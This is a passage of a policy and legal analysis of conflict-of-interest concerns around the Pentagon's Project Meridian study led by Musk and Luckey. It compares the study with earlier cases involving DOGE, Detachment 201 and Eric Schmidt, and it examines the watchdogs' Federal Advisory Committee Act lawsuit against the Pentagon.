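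The lawmakers cited an April Reuters report in which a source said officials felt they had to be "sensitive and deferential to Elon Musk because of his role in the government". Recusal can't fix this problem, because even if Musk had stayed out of every meeting on Golden Dome, the officials choosing a contractor would still have known that he ran SpaceX and was close to the president. Officers who read Meridian's report will likewise know whom Hegseth picked to lead it.

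Neither the Pentagon nor the White House appears to have published a reply to these letters, and the inspector general doesn't appear to have published a finding on Musk and Golden Dome. The lawmakers had little power to force a response because they were in the minority in both chambers and couldn't issue subpoenas on their own. Trump had also fired the Pentagon's previous inspector general. Before Trump's second term began, the inspector general's office had reportedly started reviewing whether Musk and SpaceX properly reported his meetings with foreign leaders.

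NASA answered some questions about DOGE staff and their access to confidential data belonging to SpaceX's competitors, but House Science Committee Democrats complained in April 2025 that the agency had offered only "generic affirmations" of fair purchasing and confidentiality. The Pentagon's assurance that MITRE applies safeguards to Meridian is similarly general.

Judges had found some of DOGE's changes illegal by the time of the April letter, but no court appears to have ruled on whether Musk broke the conflict-of-interest law. In February 2025, House Judiciary Democrats had urged the Justice Department and the Office of Government Ethics to act, arguing that Musk's interests were too large to be called insubstantial. No prosecution followed, but that doesn't clear him, because the Justice Department answers to the president who appointed Musk.

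Sen. Warren's office reported in June 2025 that Musk's net worth had risen by more than $100 billion since the election. The increase is weak evidence about the advice he gave. Most of his wealth was in company shares, and investors could have bid those up because they expected favors, liked SpaceX's rockets, or had some other reason.

In May 2026, SpaceX won the largest known Golden Dome satellite awards. Musk had left the government a year earlier and had since quarreled with Trump. Critics could say that he, or officials eager to please him, had shaped the program before he left. But the awards suggest that SpaceX can win this kind of work without its chief executive in a government post.

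### The executives in Detachment 201

On 13 June 2025 the Army swore in four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officers of Palantir and Meta respectively; Kevin Weil, then chief product officer of OpenAI; and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. They serve at least 112 hours a year and can keep their civilian jobs.

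The Army said at first that it would try to avoid conflicts between the executives' two roles, according to Breaking Defense (2025). In Military.com's *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025), Army spokesperson Steve Warren said the four executives were "not making acquisition decisions" and that the Army wanted competition rather than favoritism. But Military.com found "virtually no systemic oversight" of the potential conflict and reported that the executives wouldn't recuse themselves from business dealings with the Pentagon.

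A year later the Army sounded much stricter. A spokesperson, Lieutenant Colonel Orlando Howard, said recusal from any matter affecting the members' financial interests "is mandatory". The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers* reports that, according to the Army, members must also file financial disclosures and take yearly ethics training, and lawyers review each assignment.

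The two positions may not contradict each other. Sankar could keep selling Palantir's software to the Pentagon while staying out of the company's contracts whenever he is in uniform. That would satisfy Howard's rule, and Military.com's headline would still be true, but it wouldn't do much about what Sankar learns in uniform.

The Army's safeguards are still more detailed than anything the Pentagon has published about Meridian. Reviewing each assignment suits this unit especially well, because a lawyer can approve a session on ammunition supplies and keep Sankar out of one on data software. Musk and Luckey have one very large assignment, so a lawyer would have to divide it into parts before reviewing it this way.

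The public has learned more about the officers' wealth from stock-market rules than from the Army. Because Palantir is publicly traded, the public knows that Sankar sold $367.9 million of its shares in 2024. He reportedly still holds stock and options worth more than $200 million. The advocacy group Democracy Defenders Fund pointed out that comparable information wasn't available for OpenAI or Thinking Machines Lab. The information available about SpaceX and Anduril differs in the same way.

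In a letter of 1 July 2025, Democracy Defenders Fund asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate the executives' appointments. According to MeriTalk, the group warned that the executives might use their positions or non-public government information to benefit their employers.

The inspector general doesn't appear to have announced any outcome. A June 2026 article about the unit in The Next Web mentioned the request but no result. The inspector general may have found nothing wrong, may have declined to investigate or may still be working on it. The Army evidently didn't think it had to wait for the answer, because by the time that article appeared it had sworn in three more members: Dane Knecht of the internet company Cloudflare, the investor Sam Pullara and Serkan Piantino, a co-founder of Facebook's AI research group.

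Critics noticed the timing of deals by the executives' companies. OpenAI announced a $200 million Pentagon contract within days of the first ceremony, and Meta had just announced a partnership with Anduril to pursue military work. Neither deal can have come from advice the men gave as officers, because they had barely started. Google, Anthropic and xAI, which had nobody in the unit, also received AI agreements as large as OpenAI's that summer.

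Most of the nearly two dozen officials, analysts and congressional aides who spoke to Military.com supported bringing technical talent into uniform, but nearly all disliked how the Army did it. Several officials worried that any later contract for the executives' companies would look like favoritism, even if the companies had earned it. Anduril could face the same suspicion if it wins a drone contract in 2028 that it would have won anyway.

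The Army says members of the unit have since joined brainstorming sessions on topics including autonomous systems and defenses against drones, which Meridian also covers. Brainstorming leaves few records, so an inspector general would struggle to tell whether an idea came from a member's judgement or from an employer's product list.

### Eric Schmidt and his investments

Schmidt's work was the most similar to Meridian's. He chaired the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology, from 2016 to 2020. From 2018 to 2021 he also led the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to recommend ways for the United States to stay ahead of its adversaries in AI. The chairman of the House Armed Services Committee appointed him to the commission, according to a CNBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google's Eric Schmidt Helped Write AI Laws Without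 Disclosing Investments*. He probably served as a special government employee, the usual status for an outside expert on such a body.

The commission had real influence, and itself boasted that many of its recommendations had affected legislation almost immediately. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigns for tighter rules on AI and opposed much of what the commission wanted, has noted this claim.

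The main safeguard was an ethics form. Citing records it obtained through an open-government lawsuit, EPIC (January 2021) reported that Schmidt's form ran to 38 pages, when most are no longer than a dozen. The government withheld the form in full, so the public could not see which interests he had listed.

CNBC reported in October 2022, after the commission had finished its work, that Schmidt had invested in AI start-ups while he led it. His spokesperson replied that he had "given full compliance on everything", according to a copy of the report credited to Common Dreams (2024). The headline about undisclosed investments and the spokesperson's reply could both be right, because Schmidt may have listed every start-up for the commission's ethics officials without the public knowing.

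Shaub, an ethics expert then at POGO, told CNBC that someone steering the government's AI policy shouldn't be making AI investments at all. He said that if Schmidt wanted to keep investing, Schmidt could have told the public about the investments or released his whole disclosure report. The law evidently required neither, but Schmidt could have done both without anyone's permission.

Another investment took longer to become public. In 2019, while Schmidt chaired the commission, his private foundation put about $17 million into a fund that feeds into Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity group, according to Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*. The watchdog published this in April 2024, about five years after the investment and three years after the commission ended (Campaign for Accountability, *Tech Transparency Project Uncovers New Ties*, press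 release, 2024).

The discovery is awkward for Schmidt, but it is poor evidence that money shaped his advice. At the time he was publicly warning that China used AI to advance an "autocratic agenda", which an investor trying to protect a Chinese fund would be unlikely to say. His American AI investments are better evidence, since the commission wanted the government to promote AI. But he had run Google for a decade and probably believed in AI before he made those investments.

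Schmidt remained influential after the commission ended. He and two of its other leaders set up a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, with his money. Musk and Luckey could likewise keep promoting Meridian's ideas after January, when any limits MITRE has placed on the two men may have expired.

### How Meridian compares

The table compares the four cases. "Power" means formal power over decisions, and an adviser's informal influence may be greater.

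| Case | Legal status | Disclosure | Access | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk in 2025 | Special government employee | None made public | Private meetings with Hegseth; other access unclear | Led a campaign to cut spending and staff |
| Detachment 201 | Army Reserve officers | Filed with the Army, according to the Army | Senior military leaders | Advice only, according to the Army |
| Schmidt at the AI commission | Probably a special government employee | 38-page form, withheld from the public | Members of Congress and officials | Recommendations, many of which influenced laws |
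| Musk and Luckey at Meridian | Not announced | None made public | Possibly the services' own research | Recommendations to Hegseth |

In the earlier cases, the status of the people involved was public. Musk's critics in 2025 knew he was a special government employee, so they could cite the law he had to follow and ask for specific documents. The Army announced its officers' rank. But the Pentagon hadn't said by 3 November what status Musk and Luckey held in Meridian, according to The Dispute Index, so a lawmaker who asked for Luckey's disclosure form might be asking for a document that doesn't exist.

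Musk has less formal power now than he did at DOGE, so some of the 2025 complaints are a poor guide to the concerns about Meridian. At DOGE, he could push agencies to cancel a rival's contract within days, while a Meridian recommendation takes years to become a purchase. But he may now learn more that is useful to SpaceX, because Meridian looks at what the military will want next, while DOGE mostly looked at existing government spending.

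The earlier cases also suggest that outside checks are too slow for a 120-day study. The Army took about a year to describe its safeguards in detail. EPIC reported the length of Schmidt's form more than two years after the commission began. If information about Meridian comes out as slowly, the Pentagon will have the final report many months before anyone outside knows what the co-directors disclosed.

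None of this proves that the earlier safeguards failed. Musk may have recused himself scrupulously in 2025, and Army lawyers may have kept Sankar out of every meeting that touched on Palantir. Officials could have shown this with a list of the matters each man avoided, but no such list appears to be public. Without one, the public can't tell whether the promises were kept, and the Pentagon can't cite them as evidence that similar promises about Meridian will work.

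Proving that an adviser's interests changed his advice would be even harder, because it would require knowing what he would have recommended without them. Schmidt's commission did publish its recommendations, so a researcher with his 38-page form could check whether they favored his investments over other companies. Meridian's unclassified report will allow the same comparison if Musk and Luckey publish what they own. Like Schmidt, they could do that without waiting for the Pentagon.

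## The lawsuit over secrecy and balance

In the lawsuit filed on 2 November 2026, CREW, Public Citizen and POGO argue that Hegseth created a federal advisory committee and ignored the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), the 1972 law on how such committees must work. Their case doesn't depend on whether Musk and Luckey are government employees, and a judge could agree with the groups without deciding whether either man has done anything wrong. But the groups will probably lose if the judge decides that the panel belongs to MITRE rather than the Pentagon.

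### The parties and their claims

The groups sued the Pentagon, Hegseth and Emil Michael in the federal district court in Washington (No. 26-cv-3856). They sued the two men only in their official capacities, so they want orders about how the men do their jobs, not money from them. They didn't sue MITRE or any of the co-directors.

FACA doesn't expressly let private groups sue. When other plaintiffs used FACA to challenge DOGE in 2025, the government argued that the law gave them no right to sue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Trump*. The watchdogs therefore also rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people challenge unlawful decisions by federal agencies. The Pentagon could argue that Hegseth's memorandum isn't the kind of final decision that act covers, but the memorandum did start the study and set its deadline.

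Each plaintiff must also show that the Pentagon harmed it in particular, and the complaint describes slightly different harms to CREW, Public Citizen and POGO. CREW uses records that agencies release under FACA in its investigations and shares them with the public, so it loses material when a committee releases nothing. Public Citizen similarly uses open-records laws for its research, which covers Pentagon spending and AI weapons. POGO also presents itself as an expert group whose point of view the panel lacks.

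The harm from missing records should be the easiest to establish. In 2021 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, let the veterans' group VoteVets sue over a council that had never announced a meeting or published a document. POGO's complaint that the committee lacks its point of view is less certain to establish harm, because hundreds of organizations could say the same.

The groups want the court to cancel the memorandum and stop the panel's work until the Pentagon complies with FACA. In the meantime, they want the court to bar the Pentagon from accepting or acting on the panel's recommendations. According to Obis, they also asked for orders to preserve the panel's records and make them public.

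### What counts as an advisory committee

Congress held hearings in 1970 and 1971 on the problems of unbalanced advisory committees, as *The Federal Advisory Committee System* (2011) recounts. It then passed the first law to require balanced membership and public meetings. The law covers any "committee, board, commission, council, conference, panel, task force" or similar group that an agency has "established or utilized" to get advice, so the Pentagon can't avoid it by calling Meridian a project.

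Courts first ask whether the advisers form a group. The D.C. Circuit looks for an organized structure, a fixed membership and a specific purpose, a test it set out in 1993 in a case about Hillary Clinton's health care task force. If Hegseth had asked Musk and Luckey separately for their opinions, FACA wouldn't apply. Meridian has named leaders, 21 members and one report to produce, so it should meet this test fairly easily.

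An agency has *established* a group if it actually formed it. It has *utilized* a group only if it manages or controls it, which is narrower than the ordinary meaning of the word. The Supreme Court narrowed the meaning in 1989, in a case that Public Citizen lost. The Justice Department had been asking a committee of the American Bar Association, a private lawyers' organization, for its views on possible judges. The department did use the committee's advice, but the Court doubted that Congress had meant to regulate every private group the government consults.

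FACA also exempts groups made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees. That exemption can't cover a panel drawn mostly from the private sector.

### The duties and the alleged breaches

Before a new committee meets, the agency's head must formally determine that it is in the public interest. The agency must also consult the General Services Administration (GSA), which oversees the advisory committee system, and announce the committee in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The GSA can only review the plan and advise, so it couldn't have vetoed Meridian.

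The agency then files a *charter* with the congressional committees that oversee it. The charter describes the advisory committee's task, its likely cost, how often it will meet and when it will end. The advisory committee can't lawfully meet until the agency has filed the charter.

The agency must normally announce each committee meeting at least 15 days ahead. Anyone may attend or send in a written statement. A federal official must approve the agenda and attend, and the committee must keep detailed minutes. The public can read the committee's reports, drafts and working papers unless an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act applies.

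The membership must be "fairly balanced" in its points of view and in relation to the committee's functions. The agency must also keep the appointing official and special interests from inappropriately influencing the advice.

The table sets these duties beside the breaches that the groups allege in the complaint, the motion and their public statements.

| Duty | Alleged breach |
|---|---|
| Justify and announce the committee | No public justification and no notice in the Federal Register |
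| Consult the GSA | POGO's summary doesn't list this separately |
| File a charter before meeting | No charter filed or disclosed |
| Announce meetings and let the public in | Closed meetings on 30 September and 1 October |
| Give written reasons for closing a meeting | None given |
| Keep records and make them available | None released, and no sign that the panel is keeping any |
| Balance the membership | 19 of 21 members from the private sector, and nobody to press the risks of AI weapons |
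| Protect the advice from inappropriate influence | No conflict-of-interest provisions in the memorandum |

If FACA applies, most of these breaches would be easy to prove. Whether the Pentagon filed a charter before 30 September is a factual question, and it can't have given 15 days' notice of a meeting held on the day Hegseth announced the panel. The exception is balance, because the judge would have to decide how many points of view are enough.

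The Pentagon has a good precedent on the question of balance. In the early 1980s, President Reagan appointed a committee of business executives, usually called the Grace Commission, to find ways to cut government costs. Groups representing people on food aid complained that nobody on the committee spoke for those people. The courts ruled against the groups because the committee's function was to apply private-sector methods to federal spending, and executives were suited to that. The Pentagon could similarly argue that technologists are enough for Meridian because its function is to judge technology.

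A more recent case supports the watchdogs. In 2020 Judge John Bates of the same Washington court ruled that a presidential commission on policing had violated FACA. Every member was a current or former law enforcement official, and Bates said he could hardly imagine a clearer violation of the balance rule. In *NAACP Legal Defense & Educational Fund, Inc. v. Barr et al*, Bates (2021) notes that he had ruled for the plaintiff on several of its FACA claims.

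Meridian falls between these two cases. It includes people from several industries and a former Speaker of the House, so it is less one-sided than the policing commission. But the watchdogs say its subject affects public safety, the economy and the Pentagon's whole budget, and a committee with a broader task should include more views. The Pentagon could help Musk and Luckey under the criminal conflict-of-interest law by calling Meridian a study of broad policy, but that would make a panel of executives harder to defend under FACA.

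### Classified meetings

Under FACA, the head of an agency can close all or part of a meeting for any of the reasons in the Government in the Sunshine Act, a 1976 law on open meetings. These reasons include protecting trade secrets and properly classified information about national defense or foreign policy.

Meridian could use both. Nobody expects the Pentagon to open a briefing on how an enemy might disable its satellites, or a discussion of what General Atomics pays for its engines, to the public. The final report will have a classified annex, so at least some of the work on it must be secret.

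But the exception covers a meeting or part of one, not the whole committee. Hegseth would still have to give written reasons for closing a meeting, and the Pentagon would still have to publish notice of it. He would also need a charter. The panel would still have to be balanced, because a critic with a security clearance could attend closed meetings just as Luckey could.

The Pentagon's Defense Science Board worked under FACA for decades and closed many of its meetings to the public. That record makes it hard to argue that the law is unworkable for a study of future weapons. It also suggests that the watchdogs might get less access than they hope for if they win the case, since the Pentagon could lawfully close many of Meridian's discussions.

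### The Pentagon's committee or MITRE's panel

The outcome probably depends on who formed and runs the group. POGO's lawyer has rejected the idea that Meridian is a contractor's service, but the Pentagon's account of MITRE's role supports it. Two D.C. Circuit rulings help the Pentagon, and the district court has to follow them.

In the older case, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hired a federation of scientific societies for advice, and the federation assembled seven experts to consider food safety problems over the next decade. A trade publication, Food Chemical News, sued for access. The district court decided that FACA covered the panel, but the Supreme Court narrowed the law about three months later, according to vLex's copy of *Food Chemical News v. Young*.

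The D.C. Circuit reversed the decision in 1990. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on that court, wrote in its opinion that the experts were "selected and managed by a private scientific organization" under its contract with the FDA. The FDA had wanted and paid for the advice, but it hadn't formed or run the panel.

In *Byrd v. EPA*, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) hired Eastern Research Group to convene a panel of scientists to review a report on the dangers of benzene, an industrial chemical. Daniel Byrd argued that the panel was really the EPA's because the agency had thought of it and suggested possible members. The district court ruled against him because, according to the Justice Department's brief, the EPA neither established the panel nor significantly controlled its "composition, deliberations, or operations". The D.C. Circuit agreed in 1999, in an opinion by Judge Karen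 Henderson (Henderson and Williams, 1999).

These cases give the Pentagon a clear defense. It could submit a sworn statement that MITRE invited the members, calls the meetings, sets the agendas and will write the report. If all that is true, Meridian looks a lot like the benzene panel.

The weak point is that Hegseth chose the three leaders himself, which goes well beyond suggesting names to a contractor. The group also met twice before MITRE announced its role, so a judge may conclude that Hegseth formed the panel first and then asked MITRE to manage it.

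The D.C. Circuit's 2021 ruling in *VoteVets* is more encouraging for the watchdogs. VoteVets claimed that President Trump and the Department of Veterans Affairs had set up a "Mar-a-Lago Council" of three men connected with Trump's Florida club, who advised the department for nearly two years. VoteVets also alleged that the council kept no minutes, according to the opinion on FindLaw. The district court had dismissed the case, ruling that VoteVets hadn't plausibly described a structured committee or one that the government had established or utilized.

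The D.C. Circuit disagreed and revived the case, according to Justia's summary of *VoteVets Action Fund v. United States Department of Veterans Affairs* (2021). If three informal advisers could plausibly be a federal committee, a panel the defense secretary created in a signed memorandum should be too. But the court only let the suit proceed, without finding that the department had broken the law, and the case didn't involve a contractor acting as an intermediary.

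| Group | Who chose the members | Who ran it | Outcome under FACA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food safety panel (1990) | The contractor | The contractor | Not covered |
| Benzene review panel (1999) | The contractor, with suggestions from the EPA | The contractor | Not covered |
| Mar-a-Lago Council (2021) | Allegedly Trump | Allegedly Trump and the department | Suit allowed to continue |
| Project Meridian | Hegseth chose the leaders; the rest is unclear | MITRE, according to the Pentagon; Pentagon leaders, according to the watchdogs | Undecided |

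The most useful evidence would be the invitations to the other 18 members. If Michael's office sent them, the Pentagon literally formed the panel, and the watchdogs should win this part of the case. If MITRE found and invited all 18, the judge would have to decide whether choosing three leaders is enough to make the whole group the Pentagon's, which no earlier ruling described here settles.

#### Two less obvious arguments

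The Pentagon might argue that the panel doesn't advise it, because the members advise MITRE and MITRE advises Hegseth. The Grace Commission case offers some support for this argument. The courts held that the commission's task forces were outside FACA because they reported to the main committee and not to the president. But the memorandum makes the argument harder to make, because it gives the Meridian group the job of proposing solutions.

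The watchdogs have their own fallback argument, based on MITRE's unusual status. In 1997 the D.C. Circuit decided a case about a committee that the National Academy of Sciences had formed on the care of laboratory animals. The government and the academy argued for the "management and control" test, as the opinion on Justia explains, and no agency controlled the academy that closely. The court ruled against them, treating the academy as a *quasi-public* organization, one so closely tied to the government that its committees could count as the government's own.

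MITRE runs research centers that exist to serve federal agencies, so the groups could argue that it is quasi-public, like the National Academy of Sciences. The comparison is somewhat weak, because Congress chartered the academy in 1863 to advise the government, while MITRE is a private non-profit working under contracts. Congress also disliked the 1997 ruling enough to exempt the academy from most of the Federal Advisory Committee Act within the year, so the groups would be unwise to rely on this argument alone.

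### What happened in recent FACA cases

The closest recent case concerns an Energy Department report on climate change. In 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose five scientists who doubt mainstream views on the subject to write it. Two environmental groups sued in Massachusetts on 12 August and asked for a preliminary injunction two days later. In mid-September Judge William Young refused the injunction but granted the groups part of the final judgment they wanted, according to the ruling on FindLaw.

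The Energy Department had argued that the scientists were only exchanging information with officials, which FACA allows. Young rejected that argument because their report plainly gave advice on climate policy. In January 2026 he declared that the department had broken the law.

The watchdogs can easily compare Hegseth to Wright, since both men chose people who shared their enthusiasms and asked them for recommendations. But Wright had no contractor between himself and his scientists. Decisions from Massachusetts also don't bind a judge in Washington, though the judge may find Young's reasoning persuasive.

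The case also shows how hard it is to challenge a committee before it finishes its work. The department published the scientists' report in July, before anyone sued, and disbanded the group about three weeks after the lawsuit began. The watchdogs sued earlier in the process, nearly three months before Meridian's report is due.

The suits over DOGE are less helpful. Public Citizen sued on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office, over what was then meant to be an outside advisory group under Musk and Vivek Ramaswamy. It made nearly the same complaints about balance and secret meetings that it now makes about Meridian. Trump put DOGE inside the government that day, and Public Citizen withdrew its suit six weeks later, presumably because DOGE no longer looked much like an outside committee.

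Other plaintiffs continued, but in March the court refused to let them gather evidence from the government on a faster schedule. In April the government asked for dismissal, arguing among other things that DOGE had no fixed membership and gave no advice as a group, an argument that would be harder to make for Meridian.

The refusal to speed up evidence-gathering is more worrying for the watchdogs, because they may need the Pentagon's emails and its agreement with MITRE to prove who runs the panel. Gathering evidence at the ordinary pace takes months, and the study will be over by then.

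The AI commission that Eric Schmidt led is a better example of what a lawsuit can do. EPIC sued the commission for closing its meetings and withholding its records. The government argued that the commission was an agency and so couldn't also be an advisory committee. In *EPIC v AI Commission* (2020), Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that it could be both and had to follow FACA. The commission then began to hold public meetings.

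EPIC's victory didn't make Schmidt disclose his investments or stop him from leading the commission. It also came more than a year into the commission's work, which limited what it achieved. The commission still had nine months left, whereas Meridian has less than two months.

### The motion to stop the work

On the night of 16 November the three groups asked the court to act before the study ends. POGO announced the motion the next day, accusing the Pentagon of failing to meet "virtually every major requirement" of the law on advisory committees.

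The groups asked for *summary judgment*, which would settle the case without a trial. A judge can grant it if the parties don't really disagree about any fact that matters to the outcome. The groups also asked for a *preliminary injunction*, which would stop the Meridian panel's work while the case continues.

Summary judgment would be the more lasting win, but the MITRE question makes it harder to get. If a Pentagon official swears that MITRE chose the members and the groups' only contrary evidence is a speech and a memorandum, the judge may decide that the facts are in dispute. The Pentagon could also cite the benzene case and ask for judgment in its own favor.

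To get the injunction, the groups must show that they are likely to win, that they will otherwise suffer harm that can't be repaired later, and that stopping the study is fair to both sides and in the public interest. Their argument about harm is fairly strong, because minutes that the Pentagon releases in 2028 won't help anyone comment on a report that Hegseth received in January 2027.

The Pentagon's best answer is national security. The Supreme Court set out this test in a 2008 case about the Navy's use of sonar. It gave great weight to senior officers' opinions about training and lifted limits that a lower court had imposed to protect whales. Hegseth could argue that delay would help America's adversaries. But a study of the distant future is less urgent than training a crew that is about to deploy, and he chose the 120-day deadline himself.

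The request to preserve records is the most modest and probably the easiest to grant. It wouldn't slow the study or reveal any secrets, and the Pentagon could make it unnecessary by promising in writing to keep everything. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Oversight v. U.S. Department of Government Efficiency* describes a 2025 case in which a judge ordered officials to preserve records, partly because DOGE used messaging systems that delete messages and had refused to make such a promise. That order was based on other records laws, not FACA, but the concern that records could be deleted applies here too.

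The worry is reasonable, because in March 2025 Hegseth discussed planned air strikes on Yemen in a group chat on Signal, an app that can erase messages automatically. The co-directors run their own companies and probably use their own phones. An order would work best if it covered messages on personal phones and MITRE's files as well as the Pentagon's, because much of the panel's work may never pass through a government computer.

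#### Where the case stood in early December

No ruling or hearing appears to have been announced by 5 December, and neither POGO's releases nor Obis's article names the judge. The Dispute Index found no public response from the Pentagon the day after the lawsuit began, and none seems to have appeared since.

The government's silence doesn't mean much yet, because it normally has 60 days to answer a complaint, which takes it into January. Under the Washington court's local rules, it has seven days to oppose a request for an injunction, unless the judge sets another schedule. The same rules call for a hearing within 21 days if the plaintiffs ask for one and explain the urgency. That would be by 7 December, though judges often choose a later date.

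The Massachusetts judge took about five weeks to rule on the similar motion against the Energy Department. At that pace, a decision on Meridian would come shortly before Christmas, with more than five weeks of the study left. An appeal could use up most of that time.

### What a win would change

A complete win would stop the panel from meeting until the Pentagon had filed a charter, announced the committee and added members with other views. The Pentagon could do this in a few weeks. But even if it finished everything else by 20 December, the 15-day notice would delay the next meeting until 4 January, leaving 24 days before the report is due. Hegseth would probably have to extend the deadline or accept a thinner report.

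The public would gain more from the records than from the meetings. Agendas and drafts could show whether Luckey or a MITRE analyst proposed the passage on uncrewed aircraft, and what the military services told the co-directors, at least in outline. The Pentagon would black out classified details and other companies' trade secrets, but dates, names and topics would still help a rival that suspected unfair treatment.

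Courts can order the release of records even when they won't stop a committee's work. Matthew Dunlap, Maine's secretary of state, sued a presidential commission on voting that he belonged to because it was keeping documents from him. The judge in *Dunlap v Commission* (2017) granted his request for past and future documents and found his other requests premature. A similar ruling is quite possible for Meridian, although Dunlap had a stronger claim than an outside group because he was entitled to take part in the commission's work.

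Adding members would not have to change the panel much, because FACA sets no quota. Hegseth could appoint two or three skeptics and keep everyone else, and he wouldn't have to choose anyone from POGO. The skeptics would have no veto, but they could read the drafts and write a dissent.

A ban on using the report would be the strongest remedy and the hardest to get. In a 1998 case about a panel that reviewed a laser-fusion project for the Energy Department, the D.C. Circuit called such a ban a remedy of last resort. Bates ruled against the policing commission but eventually let it publish its report with a notice about the violation. A similar notice on Meridian's report would embarrass the Pentagon but wouldn't stop it from buying drones.

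Even a full ban would be hard to enforce. Hegseth and Michael can't forget what they have already heard, and an Air Force officer could reach the same conclusion about wingmen independently. The Pentagon could also ask MITRE's analysts to write their own study without a panel. If they worked independently, FACA wouldn't apply and the conflict-of-interest problem would shrink.

By the time Byrd's appeal reached the D.C. Circuit, the benzene panel had finished its work and he had dropped his request for an injunction. The court still let him seek a declaration that the EPA had broken the law, because he could have used that declaration to challenge the panel's findings. The watchdogs could also continue their lawsuit after 28 January, but Hegseth would already have read the report they were arguing about.

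The Pentagon could also disband the panel, as Trump did with the voting commission 12 days after Dunlap's victory. That would end the meetings, but Hegseth could keep consulting Musk and Luckey one at a time, which FACA doesn't regulate. Outsiders might then learn even less about their advice than they would from a badly run committee.

#### What it wouldn't change

A win for the groups wouldn't force any member to recuse himself. FACA deals with conflicts mainly by requiring committees to include opposing views and meet in public, so people with large financial interests can lawfully serve on a balanced and open committee. Musk could lead every discussion of satellites at a meeting that fully complied with FACA. The judge wouldn't have to order him to sell shares or to bar SpaceX from future competitions, and the groups haven't asked for either.

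The lawsuit could indirectly force the Pentagon to decide Musk's and Luckey's formal status. Agencies must check advisory committee members' interests against the ethics laws, and they normally appoint outside members as either special government employees or representatives. If the Pentagon made Musk and Luckey special government employees, the criminal conflict-of-interest law would cover their work on Meridian, if it doesn't already.

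But a ruling that Meridian is an advisory committee would also make the easier of the two waivers available. With that waiver, Luckey could lawfully recommend the kind of aircraft his company makes.
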